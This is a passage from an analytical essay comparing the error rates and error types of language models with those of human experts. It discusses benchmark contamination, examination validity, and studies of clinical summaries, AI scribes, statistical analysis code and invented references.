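Their next experiment tested whether models depend on familiar wording. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other MMLU questions in six subjects, once as a paraphrase and once with indirect references, such as describing something a person did instead of naming the person. They gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. Average accuracy was 61.5 percent on the original questions, 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the indirect versions. The drop from the original to the indirect versions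 was 7.0 points overall and 19.8 points on the law questions.

These drops are weaker evidence of memorisation than they look, because indirect wording could make a question harder for anyone, and no people took the reworded test. Compared with the originals, GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases and about the same on the indirect versions, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions. GPT-4o may sometimes have reworded a question in a way that only it could follow.

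The law figure comes from only about 17 questions. The paper's breakdown by subject implies an average drop of 11.5 points, but its breakdown by model gives 7.0. Reddy M and Karmakar connect the large drop in law to contamination, but no law subject is among the 15 most contaminated subjects they list. They did not reword any medical questions.

In a third experiment, the researchers hid one of the wrong options in each of the 513 questions and asked the models to write it out, or hid a long word in the question and asked for that. On average, the models showed signs of having memorised 72.5 percent of the questions. They reproduced 14.2 percent of the hidden options exactly, which is hard to explain entirely by luck, although some MMLU options list the combinations of "true" and "false", so anyone could supply the missing one. Most of the 72.5 percent comes from easier tasks, such as filling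 in the missing word. A doctor who had never seen the question could complete "a 60-year-old man comes to the clinic with chest ...", so that figure is probably much too high.

DeepSeek-R1's results seem more likely to come from a fault in running the model or reading its answers than from the special kind of memorisation that Reddy M and Karmakar see in them. The model got 29.2 percent of the original questions right, barely more than guessing would give, and never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly. But *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it got 96.1 percent of a set of USMLE questions right.

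How much contamination matters depends heavily on which estimate is right. If a model scores 90 percent, the worst case is that it got every question it had seen right. If it had seen 13.8 percent of the questions, its accuracy on the rest would be (0.90 − 0.138)/0.862, or about 88 percent, which is still comfortably enough to pass most examinations. If it had seen 72.5 percent, its accuracy on the rest would be (0.90 − 0.725)/0.275, or about 64 percent, which might not be enough.

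A more direct way to test for contamination is to write new questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) compared published questions with new ones written by experts and found no detectable difference in accuracy. The models answered nearly all the questions of both kinds correctly, which left little room for a difference to appear but also shows that they could answer medical questions they hadn't seen. So although contamination is a good reason to distrust a small lead on an old public benchmark, it doesn't adequately explain why models do so well on medical multiple-choice questions in general.

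### Whether right answers go with related abilities

A high score on new questions shows that a model can answer more questions of the same kind. If it gets 95 percent on one random sample of examination questions, it should get about 95 percent on another. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that the score also shows that the model can do the related things a person with that score could do.

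*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a failure called "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. A model has it when it answers every question in a keystone set correctly but still misunderstands the concept being tested. A keystone set is a set of questions that a person could answer correctly only by understanding the concept. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then produced text in which the words that should have rhymed didn't, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme. It is hard to imagine a person doing all three.

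To measure how common this is, the researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones. Some of the poems in the test came from competitions held after the models' training had ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

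Even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed on 40 percent of the writing tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 28 percent of the examples, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. (The paper reports the 28 percent as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at writing examples, failed on 23 percent of those tasks.

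The researchers also had models write an example of a concept, then asked them separately whether the example fit the concept. The two answers conflicted about 32 percent of the time for GPT-4o but less than 2 percent of the time for o3-mini. So some models have conflicting versions of a concept, while others are mostly consistent even where they are wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. Their proof supports a weaker claim, that a keystone set works for models if the possible interpretations are the same for models as for people. A test can also work when models have strange misunderstandings, as long as no model with such a misunderstanding can pass it. Examiners could in principle add questions that catch these misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a version of this by requiring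 several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. Their results therefore count strongly against giving models an unchanged examination for people, and moderately against repairing it by adding a few questions.

A larger weakness is that the researchers had no human control group. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but people can also state a rule and then misapply it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who could explain the difference between odd and even numbers often misclassified 798 as odd. The human failure rate on the 32 concepts is surely above zero, and without measuring it, we can't tell how unusual the models' 40 percent is. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025,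 so current ones may do much better.

Some model failures that look inhuman have turned out to depend on the test conditions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments with sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where the verb "holds" has to match "man". Early language models did worse than guessing on such sentences, and people generally did better. But only the people had received instructions. When another researcher gave a small model two example sentences first, it did at least as well as people.

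Equal scores can also depend on different factors in people and models. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked 160 people and six models to form the plurals of made-up words such as "sottle" in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. The models were about as accurate as people, but they did better in English and Spanish, which have far more speakers and text online, than in Catalan and Greek. Community size predicted the models' accuracy better than grammatical complexity did.

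If medical knowledge works the same way, a model with a doctor's score might do worse than the doctor on diseases that people rarely write about, even simple ones. This is speculative, and the medical genetics study found no difference between the two languages used for its questions. But an examination would miss such a gap, because examiners choose questions to cover what doctors need to know, not topics that are scarce online.

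### Which questions are hard

A student's errors fall mostly on the hard questions, so examiners can assume that a student who scores 90 percent knows the basics. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this holds for several families of models. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but the larger and more heavily tuned ones had no range of easy questions on which they could be trusted not to err. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, described a mismatch between where people expect models to fail and where they do in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*.

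Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from models that came out too late for their paper, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they searched for failures, the collection shows that such errors still occurred but not how often.

Li and colleagues checked this more systematically, using the licensing examination. They tested 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on 667 USMLE questions, each of which more than 300 medical students had answered in field tests. They then compared how hard each question was for the students and for the models. The rank correlation was 0.134, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 would mean no relation.

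The correlation is low partly because the models did well. On about three-quarters of the questions, at least 90 percent of the models answered correctly, so those questions barely differ in difficulty for models. On SAT mathematics questions, where the models had more trouble, the correlation was 0.386.

The errors that worried Zhou and colleagues were rarer here. Among the third of the questions that students found easiest, there was none that most of the 21 models got wrong. This is reassuring, but up to ten models could have failed any one of these questions without changing that result, so it doesn't show that any particular model is safe on easy questions.

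The hard questions are a bigger problem for interpreting the score. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70.4 percent were each solved by over 90 percent of the models. An examiner learns a lot about a student who solves a question that only strong students can answer, but very little about a model that solves a question nearly every model gets right, including weak ones. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, got 71 percent of the USMLE questions right but only 23 percent of the SAT mathematics questions. Nobody would expect a student with that mathematics score to come close to passing a medical examination. Either the medical questions reward a kind of recall that even small models have, or the training data included those questions or very similar ones. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one, a mark that separates competent from incompetent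 students need not separate good models from bad ones.

Li and colleagues also conclude that models can't predict which questions they will get wrong, because the models rated the questions they failed as only slightly harder than the others. But the researchers had asked how hard each question would be for students, and had shown the models the correct answer. A skilled teacher might rate a question as easy for students and still get it wrong, so these ratings are weak evidence about whether models can predict their own errors.

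### What users infer from a good answer

Most users try a few questions on a model, rather than a full examination, and guess from the answers what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that relying on these guesses can make a more capable model perform worse in use.

If one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind, the second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem will reasonably conclude that it can do all three kinds. If the user gives it equal numbers of each, it will get two-thirds of them right. The same user will give the first model only arithmetic problems, which it will always get right.

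Vafa and colleagues studied how people make such inferences by asking participants how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showing them how it had answered a different question and asking again. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks. People did not change their minds for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, but when they did, the changes were regular enough for a program to predict. The researchers used these predictions to estimate how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones when mistakes mattered a lot, because a few good answers made people too confident.

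The participants were recruited from an online survey site and saw a single answer from an unnamed, hypothetical model. A doctor who used one system every day would learn some of its weaknesses. GPT-4 is also old by now, and trusting a model too widely does less harm the more questions it gets right. Still, the USMLE results suggest that well after GPT-4, models continued to have difficulty with different questions than people do, and a user who judges a model as he would a colleague will misjudge it wherever the two differ.

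### Whether people and models fail on the same questions

Two test-takers with the same score may fail on the same questions or on completely different ones. *Error consistency* is how far two test-takers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A common measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement is what would occur if their errors were independent.

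Suppose two test-takers each get 90 out of 100 questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, for an expected agreement of 82 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, and they share 5 errors, compared with 1 expected by chance. The raw agreement of 90 percent is much less informative, since even two test-takers who shared no errors would agree on 80 percent.

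Faulty answer keys make error rates look more alike, and they can also make error consistency appear where there is none. In the example, the 5 shared errors could all be on questions with a wrong key. Removing those questions would then lower κ from 0.44 to about −0.06.

A large gap in accuracy limits how high κ can be. If a model gets 90 percent of the questions right and a person gets 60 percent, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 70 percent of them, and κ can't exceed about 0.29. A model that is much more accurate than people will therefore have a low κ with them, even if it fails only on questions that people also fail.

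The two most informative recent studies of shared errors report correlations instead of κ. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday stories to complete. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often say "warmer". Small changes in wording greatly affect accuracy. In a follow-up with the same story, 79 percent of people answered correctly when the food was coffee, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew.

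People got 71 percent of the original set right. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the stories into 22 groups by topic and format, and people and gemma-4-12b, a small open model, tended to do badly on the same groups, with a correlation of 0.89. That was the highest correlation for any model tested, and the match on individual stories was only moderate. But the match held across many models, and people who saw a story twice tended to repeat their mistakes, so carelessness can't explain the result. Schneier and Sanders's description of model errors as seemingly random doesn't fit these findings well.

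The researchers also looked for the source of the resemblance inside the models by switching off selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The models' answers became much less like people's when the researchers switched off the heads that responded to the objects in a story, such as a painting or a mountain. Switching off those that responded to the relation being tested, such as north or south, had less effect. This is good evidence that the models give human-like answers by matching familiar content. It is reasonable to guess that people do the same, but nobody can run the experiment on them.

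The resemblance was weaker in the most accurate models. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, and both avoided mistakes that people make. Gemma-4-12b, which matched people most closely, got only 61 percent. The finding supports the view that models can err as people do, but it applies least to the models that someone would want to use in place of an expert.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared the wrong answers that people and models gave to ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The human answers came from a collection with more than 1,700 participants, and the model answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Stronger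 models exist, and the best now solve nearly all of these puzzles.

For each wrong answer, a language model tried to edit a program for the correct rule until the program produced that answer. This worked for about half of the human errors and 51 to 63 percent of the errors in each of the four model set-ups. The edited programs showed what rule the solver might have followed. People and models both tended to use rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was picking the wrong feature, for example colouring the rightmost shape red when the rule was to colour the rarest one.

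The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors, using the 56 puzzles on which people and all four set-ups had made mistakes. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier given one human and one model error on the same puzzle ranks them correctly. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69 with all the models pooled, and between 0.68 and 0.77 for the two set-ups that were less accurate than people. They scored between 0.57 and 0.63 for the two that were more accurate than people, which was not reliably better than guessing.

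That last result doesn't show that the errors are the same. Fifty-six puzzles is a small sample, and the classifiers used only rough counts of the operations in each program. The comparison also left out the errors that no edited program could reproduce, which may be the strangest ones.

The models and people also tended to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and those of each model set-up was only 0.30 to 0.34. The correlation between pairs of set-ups was higher, at 0.49 to 0.82, though three of the four set-ups used the same model. The medical genetics study likewise found that models from different families chose identical wrong answers on the hardest questions, so a model used to check another may miss its errors.

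Studdiford and Lupyan found that better models were less like people in everyday reasoning, while LeGris and colleagues found that better models were harder to tell from people on the puzzles. The first study measured which questions the models failed, and the second used classifiers to compare wrong answers on puzzles that everyone had failed. Both findings can hold, because a strong model may fail on fewer and different questions than people do and still make human-like mistakes when it does fail.

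This gives some support to the defender of the optimistic argument who says that model errors resemble expert errors in the ways that matter for correcting them. But the evidence comes from ordinary people doing everyday reasoning and grid puzzles, not from experts. On the medical examination, the closest of these tests to expert work, a question's difficulty for students barely predicted its difficulty for models.

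Even if a model's score and kinds of mistakes closely resemble people's, we can't predict from them how far its errors could be reduced. At medium effort, GPT-OSS-120B got 51 percent of the puzzles right, not far below the 60 percent that people got on a first attempt. At high effort, it got 72 percent, so its error rate fell from 49 to 28 percent.

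## What comparisons on professional work have found

Examinations don't test most of what experts do at work, such as writing up a patient's hospital stay or analysing an unfamiliar dataset. Several research teams have given such tasks to both a model and professionals. Most of them studied clinical writing, and their results differ on whether the model or the professionals made more errors.

### The study behind the optimistic inference

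In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024), Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues explicitly reasoned that since a model made fewer errors than experts, using it would reduce errors. They tested eight models on summarizing medical texts. The best was GPT-4, which received each text along with similar texts and their expert-written summaries. Ten physicians compared its summaries with the experts' without knowing which was which.

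GPT-4 had to turn a radiologist's findings into a brief conclusion, a patient's rambling question into one of at most 15 words, and an intensive care progress note into a list of three to seven problems. Physicians preferred the model's summary in 36 percent of cases and a human expert's in 19 percent, and had no preference in the other 45 percent.

The researchers also counted three types of fabricated information. The model misinterpreted ambiguous text in 6 percent of samples, compared with 9 percent for the experts. It changed a correct fact into an incorrect one in 2 percent, compared with 4 percent for the experts. It invented something that nobody could infer from the source text in 5 percent, compared with 12 percent for the experts. The researchers call these inventions hallucinations whether the model or an expert wrote them, and conclude that using models "could actually reduce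 fabricated information in clinical practice".

Experts do make such errors. One physician noticed that a problem list included a urinary tract infection with no basis in the notes. The physician assumed that the model had made it up, but the human expert had.

Still, 12 percent probably overstates how often the experts wrote something false. The radiology conclusions came from real hospital reports, written by radiologists who had seen the scans, but the study checked each conclusion only against the written findings. Anything a radiologist saw on the scan and mentioned only in the conclusion would count as an invention. In another case, a patient's question mentioned "diabetes and neuropathy". The model repeated the phrase, while the expert wrote "diabetic neuropathy", meaning nerve damage caused by diabetes. The expert went beyond the text but may well have been right about the patient.

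The model's summaries were also short, averaging 15 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) depending on the task, so a rate of 5 percent per summary doesn't apply to a document of a page or more.

### Later studies

Discharge summaries are longer and harder to write, because the writer has to piece together a whole hospital stay for the next doctor. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part for 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco. For each stay, two hospital physicians separately checked GPT-4 Turbo's version and the physician's original against all the earlier notes and listed the errors.

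*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments of a Dutch hospital. GPT-4o, running inside the hospital's record system, wrote one summary in each pair. Two clinicians scored both summaries and said whether they would trust them in routine care.

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the notes that go with a patient from the emergency department to a ward. Their system used Llama 2 7B, trained further on 1,500 cases from one New York hospital. Three physicians rated the system's notes and the original notes for 50 patients.

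Two other studies tested AI scribes, programs that transcribe a consultation and draft the note. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, tested the scribe made by Suki, the company where most of them worked. They gave recordings of 97 visits to the scribe and to one physician in each of five specialties.

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for American veterans, published a larger test of AI scribes in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The scores are in epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Federal Practitioner reports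 three human notes per visit, or 15 in total, which doesn't quite fit with 18 clinicians.

Outside medicine, *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared one of OpenAI's models with teams of statisticians on a data analysis task.

| Study and task | Who did the work | Unit | Model | People | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Veen and colleagues, short medical summaries | GPT-4; medical experts | Samples with an invented statement | 5% | 12% | Some experts knew more than the source text contained |
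| Williams and colleagues, discharge summaries | GPT-4 Turbo; hospital physicians | Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 | Physicians may have known things missing from the notes |
| The same | The same | Invented statements per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 | The difference could be chance |
| Hartman and colleagues, handoff notes | Adapted Llama 2 7B; emergency physicians | Ratings at the second-worst safety level | 7.3% | 0.7% | Small model; raters had helped to build the system |
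| Palm and colleagues, notes on visits | Suki's scribe; five physicians | Notes with an invented statement | 31% | 20% | One physician per specialty |
| Mehri and colleagues, discharge summaries | GPT-4o; hospital physicians | Summaries that both reviewers trusted | 85.3% | 95.5% | Reviewers could not check the patient's record |
| VHA study (epocrates), notes on staged visits | 11 scribes; 18 clinicians | Quality out of 50, on three of the five visits | 20.3, 34.8, 32.8 | 43.8, 42.2, 38.4 | Few visits; unnamed products |
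| Perrett and colleagues, data analysis | ChatGPT Codex 5.2; nine expert teams | Programs wrong by over 100 billion standard deviations | 2 of 20 | 0 of 9 | One model and one task |

The model did better than people only in making fewer invented statements, in the Stanford study and, less clearly, in the UCSF study. In both studies, the people had information that the model lacked.

### What the doctors knew

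The UCSF physicians wrote their summaries as part of their job, when the patients went home, so they may have known things that nobody had written down. For example, if a doctor had just phoned a patient's daughter and wrote that she would look after him, the reviewers would find no trace of this in the notes and count it as an invention. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that some physicians may have misremembered.

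The physicians in Palm and colleagues' study had not been at the visits, and they worked from the same recording, transcript and background information as the AI scribe. Reviewers found invented statements in 20 percent of the physicians' notes and 31 percent of the scribe's. Because these physicians had no private knowledge of the visits, such knowledge can't explain all the invented statements found in physicians' notes.

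The people did better than the model when both had the same information, but apparently worse when the people knew more. We would expect this if reviewers had mistaken some of the doctors' knowledge for made-up information. This is only weak evidence, because the studies also used different models, documents and reviewers.

The Dutch study had the opposite problem, because its reviewers couldn't see the patient's record. They could spot a false statement only if it was implausible or contradicted something else on the page. Mehri and colleagues report that the reviewers found no hallucinations in the model's summaries, but a plausible wrong dose would probably have passed.

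### Which people, and under what conditions

The result can also depend on who the experts are. In Palm and colleagues' study, notes by the only physician covering obstetrics and gynaecology scored 4.75 out of 5 on average. The two reviewers in that specialty preferred them to the scribe's notes in 88 and 65 percent of their comparisons. In general medicine, the reviewers preferred the physician's notes in only 30 and 10 percent. A company that tested its scribe in only one of these specialties would therefore reach a conclusion that didn't hold in the other. Because each specialty had only one physician author, the study can't show whether the specialty or the author made the difference.

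Palm and colleagues expect that a physician who had seen the patient and had time to write an ideal note would do considerably better than the people who wrote the notes in their study. That seems right, but in a survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 44 percent of hospital physicians said they were too busy to write good discharge summaries. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs to know how well its doctors write under normal working conditions, while a researcher who wants to know what expertise can achieve needs the ideal note. The UCSF and Dutch studies come closer to measuring how doctors normally write, and neither scribe study measured normal or ideal notes.

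The two scribe studies used versions of the same quality scale but found very different gaps between scribes and clinicians. Suki's scribe averaged 4.20 out of 5 and the physicians 4.25. In the VHA study, the scribes scored 20.3 out of 50 on a visit about back pain and the clinicians scored 43.8. The scribes' score averages about 2 out of 5 on each of the ten criteria.

The recordings probably explain part of this. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings that were too poor to transcribe, while the VHA researchers added background noise to the back pain visit. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the other visits had accented speech, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. An AI scribe converts speech to text, from which a language model then writes the note, so a bad note may start with a transcription error. The clinicians listened to the same noisy recording and did much better.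 On the other two visits for which epocrates reports significant differences, the gaps were 7.4 and 5.6 points.

The VHA scores are also averages across 11 products, and the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for particular vendors, so a hospital can't tell whether the scribe it is considering scored well. Palm and colleagues tested a single product that their own company sells. That is normally a reason for caution, but their finding on hallucinations was unfavorable to the company.

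The length of the source material may also matter. GPT-4 did well at Stanford with texts that averaged about 1,000 tokens at most, while the notes for a single stay at UCSF could run to 31,000 tokens. Llama 2 could process only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so Hartman and colleagues had to shorten the emergency records. Its notes were worse than the physicians' on every quality the raters scored, and its rate of incorrect content was 9.6 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for the physicians. All these models are old, and newer ones can process far more text at once, so the scores may be out of date even if the reasons for the differences still apply.

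### Which errors count

In a comparison of summaries at UCSF, GPT-4 Turbo made 60 percent more errors in total than physicians did, but slightly fewer invented statements. Dario Amodei's guess that models hallucinate less than people might therefore be true in this setting. The model left out relevant information 1.75 times per summary, compared with 0.86 for the physicians, and got facts wrong 0.93 times, compared with 0.65.

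The reviewers also rated how much harm each error could do, from 0 to 7. The average was almost the same for the model's errors (1.35) and the physicians' (1.34). But the model made more errors per summary, so its errors added up to 3.9 points of potential harm per summary, compared with 2.4 for the physicians. These totals are crude, since two minor errors may not be as bad as one that is twice as serious. However, the reviewers also rated the model's summaries as more harmful when they judged each summary as a whole, at 0.84 compared with 0.36. Both of these ratings are below the score for mild distress or inconvenience.

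The worst errors were about equally common. Reviewers found six errors in the model's 100 summaries that could cause permanent harm or worse, and five in the physicians'. All but one of these eleven errors were omissions, which a count of hallucinations would not include.

Asking readers which document they prefer doesn't solve the problem. In the journal version of their study, Palm and colleagues report that reviewers preferred the scribe's notes in 47 percent of comparisons and the physicians' in 39 percent, although the scribe's notes more often contained invented statements. The reviewers also found the scribe's notes more thorough and better organised, which are real advantages, but a note can have both and still give the wrong diagnosis.

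Automated scores can be even more misleading. Hartman and colleagues used several scores that measure how closely a note matches a reference, and the model beat the physicians on all of them. On one measure of shared word pairs, the model scored 0.322 and the physicians 0.088. The team had corrected and annotated the reference notes, and the model had learned from notes prepared in the same way. This gave it an advantage over the physicians, who wrote their notes for use on the ward rather than to match the references.

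### What averages leave out

The Dutch study shows that two groups of documents can have the same typical quality but different numbers of bad ones. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the model and the physicians. But 43 of the model's summaries were distrusted by at least one reviewer, compared with 13 of the physicians'. Nine of the model's summaries were rejected by both reviewers, compared with none of the physicians'.

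Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Half of these left out the course of the patient's illness in hospital, which a discharge summary is mainly meant to record. The study also excluded six cases in which the system failed to produce a usable summary, though a hospital using the system would have to deal with such cases.

Reviewers may have distrusted some summaries because they recognised a model's style. In earlier work by the same group, clinicians could usually tell which summaries a model had written, although they trusted both kinds about equally. Style seems unlikely to explain the reviewers' distrust of summaries with missing sections.

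Perrett and colleagues found a much more extreme version of this pattern. They used a 2016 competition in which each team of statisticians wrote one program to analyse 7,700 datasets that the team couldn't see. In each dataset, some people had received a treatment, but not at random, and the program had to estimate how much the treatment had affected them. The organisers had generated the outcomes artificially, so they knew the right answers.

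The researchers gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times and ran each of the 20 programs it wrote. They measured the error with

RMSE = √[ (1/7700) × Σ ((estimate<sub>i</sub> − true effect<sub>i</sub>) / σ<sub>i</sub>)² ],

where σ<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation of the outcome in dataset *i*. Dividing by σ<sub>i</sub> puts all the datasets on the same scale, on which statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 large.

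Three programs failed to run. Eight did about as well as the middling teams, and four did worse. The other five had errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations. The human entries' errors varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.029.

The mean error of the 17 programs that ran is about 19 billion, which isn't close to the error of any of them. A pass rate would be easier to understand, but "8 out of 20" doesn't distinguish a program that crashes from one that is wrong by 219 billion standard deviations.

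A smaller error can be more dangerous than a larger one. Anyone who sees an estimated effect of 100 billion standard deviations will know that something has gone wrong, and a crash is even harder to miss. The program with an error of about 3 worries me more, only because its output could pass for a result.

Its estimates were too low by 2.8 standard deviations on average, so it was wrong in the same direction on most of the datasets. A busy manager might not question such a large effect, though a statistician probably would.

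RMSE is an average, so it doesn't show how many datasets went wrong. Because the formula squares each error, an error of about 19 trillion standard deviations on a single dataset would produce the figure of 219 billion, even if the program got the other 7,699 exactly right. But the program may instead have failed on thousands of datasets. Someone with only one dataset to analyse would face a very different risk in each case.

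Perrett and colleagues traced the extreme errors to subtle mistakes in the code, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error. The eight better programs all used an established statistical package, while the five worst tried to implement a different method from scratch.

Besides covering only one model and one task, the comparison sets each human team's considered choice, presumably made after some testing, against the model's first attempts. No team was asked to start from scratch twenty times, as the model was. In reply to a related objection, the researchers argue that better prompts would reflect the expertise of whoever wrote them. That is fair for prompts, but it doesn't apply to letting the model test its own code, which would presumably have caught the three programs that didn't run.

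OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares ChatGPT's work with samples from people in knowledge jobs. Perrett and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5.2 performed at or above the human level 74.9 percent of the time. The human's work was better in the other 25.1 percent, but the headline figure doesn't show by how much. Suppose a firm saves $100 on each of 100 jobs by using the model. If the 25 or so worse results contain only clumsy formatting, the firm is nearly $10,000 better off, but if one of them contains a mistake that costs $20,000, the firm loses money even though the benchmark score is the same.

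### Wrong page numbers and invented sources

Scholars sometimes cite papers that don't support their point. This is a different error from citing papers that don't exist, as models sometimes do, so the rates of the two aren't directly comparable.

If an author gives page 412 instead of page 421, a reader can still find the source and check the claim. If the source is real but doesn't support the claim, the reader can discover that by reading it. If the source doesn't exist, the reader may spend an hour searching before she realises this. An author who gives a wrong page number may also still have read the source carefully, which is impossible if the source was invented.

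The rates have different denominators as well. Only a real source can be misquoted, so a misquotation rate leaves out invented ones. Let *f* be the share of references that are invented and *q* the share of real references that don't support the claim. The share of all references that fail to support their claims is then

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *q*.

Suppose scholars invent no references but misquote 20 percent of their sources, while a model invents 10 percent of its references and misquotes 15 percent of the rest. (These numbers are made up.) Comparing the model's invention rate with the scholars' misquotation rate would suggest that the model errs half as often. When both kinds of error are counted, 23.5 percent of the model's references fail, compared with 20 percent of the scholars'.

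On HalluHard's research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search made claims that its cited sources didn't support about four times as often as it cited sources wrongly. Checking only whether the references exist would therefore miss most of these errors.

A human baseline is also getting harder to find. Perrett and colleagues cite recent work that found invented references throughout the academic literature, and a case in which a leading law firm cited non-existent court decisions in its filings. If researchers used chatbots to write these papers, an audit of their references would partly measure chatbot errors. Papers from before 2022 would make a better human baseline.

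### From a lower error rate to replacing people

Suppose that a model really does make fewer errors than experts on some task. Van Veen and colleagues inferred that using it could reduce errors in practice, but this also depends on what happens to the errors afterwards. The expected harm from one document is roughly

Σ<sub>k</sub> *n*<sub>k</sub> × (1 − *c*<sub>k</sub>) × *h*<sub>k</sub>,

where *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of errors of type *k*, *c*<sub>k</sub> is the share of them that someone catches, and *h*<sub>k</sub> is the average harm done by those that nobody catches. A head-to-head study usually measures *n*<sub>k</sub>, sometimes estimates *h*<sub>k</sub>, and rarely measures *c*<sub>k</sub>.

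The same formula shows how a model with a higher error rate could still be useful. At UCSF, the model's summaries had 3.9 points of potential harm and the physicians' had 2.4. A doctor editing the model's draft would have to remove about 38 percent of the harm to match a physician's unchecked summary. Omissions made up 60 percent of the model's errors, so if she corrected every false or invented statement but noticed none of the omissions, she would remove about 40 percent of the errors, which is barely enough.

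Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are also harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. In the same article, Taylor Anderson, a physician who has tested scribes, pointed out that the VHA study didn't look at edited notes, which are the ones that end up in a patient's chart. The Dutch study didn't either, although clinicians at that hospital now have to review and edit the model's drafts. Their choice is between writing a summary and correcting one, which trials of doctors working with a model address more directly.

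Each of these studies can support a choice between the model and the people it tested on the same task. The Dutch hospital has good reason not to send out GPT-4o's summaries unread, since at least one reviewer distrusted about one in seven of them. The hospital would need new data to decide about a newer model. Comparing GPT-4o's summaries with the doctors' also can't show whether a better prompt would have made GPT-4o include the missing sections.

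## Why experts and models err, and whether hallucination is inevitable

A pharmacist who hands over tablets of the wrong strength may have picked up the box next to the right one, forgotten a change of dose she agreed to on the phone, or believed that the wrong strength was the right one. An audit would count one error in each case, but moving the boxes apart would help only with the first kind of error, and a lecture on dosage only with the third. The optimistic argument depends on similar error rates having similar causes, which isn't reliably true even of two pharmacists.

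### Slips, lapses and mistakes

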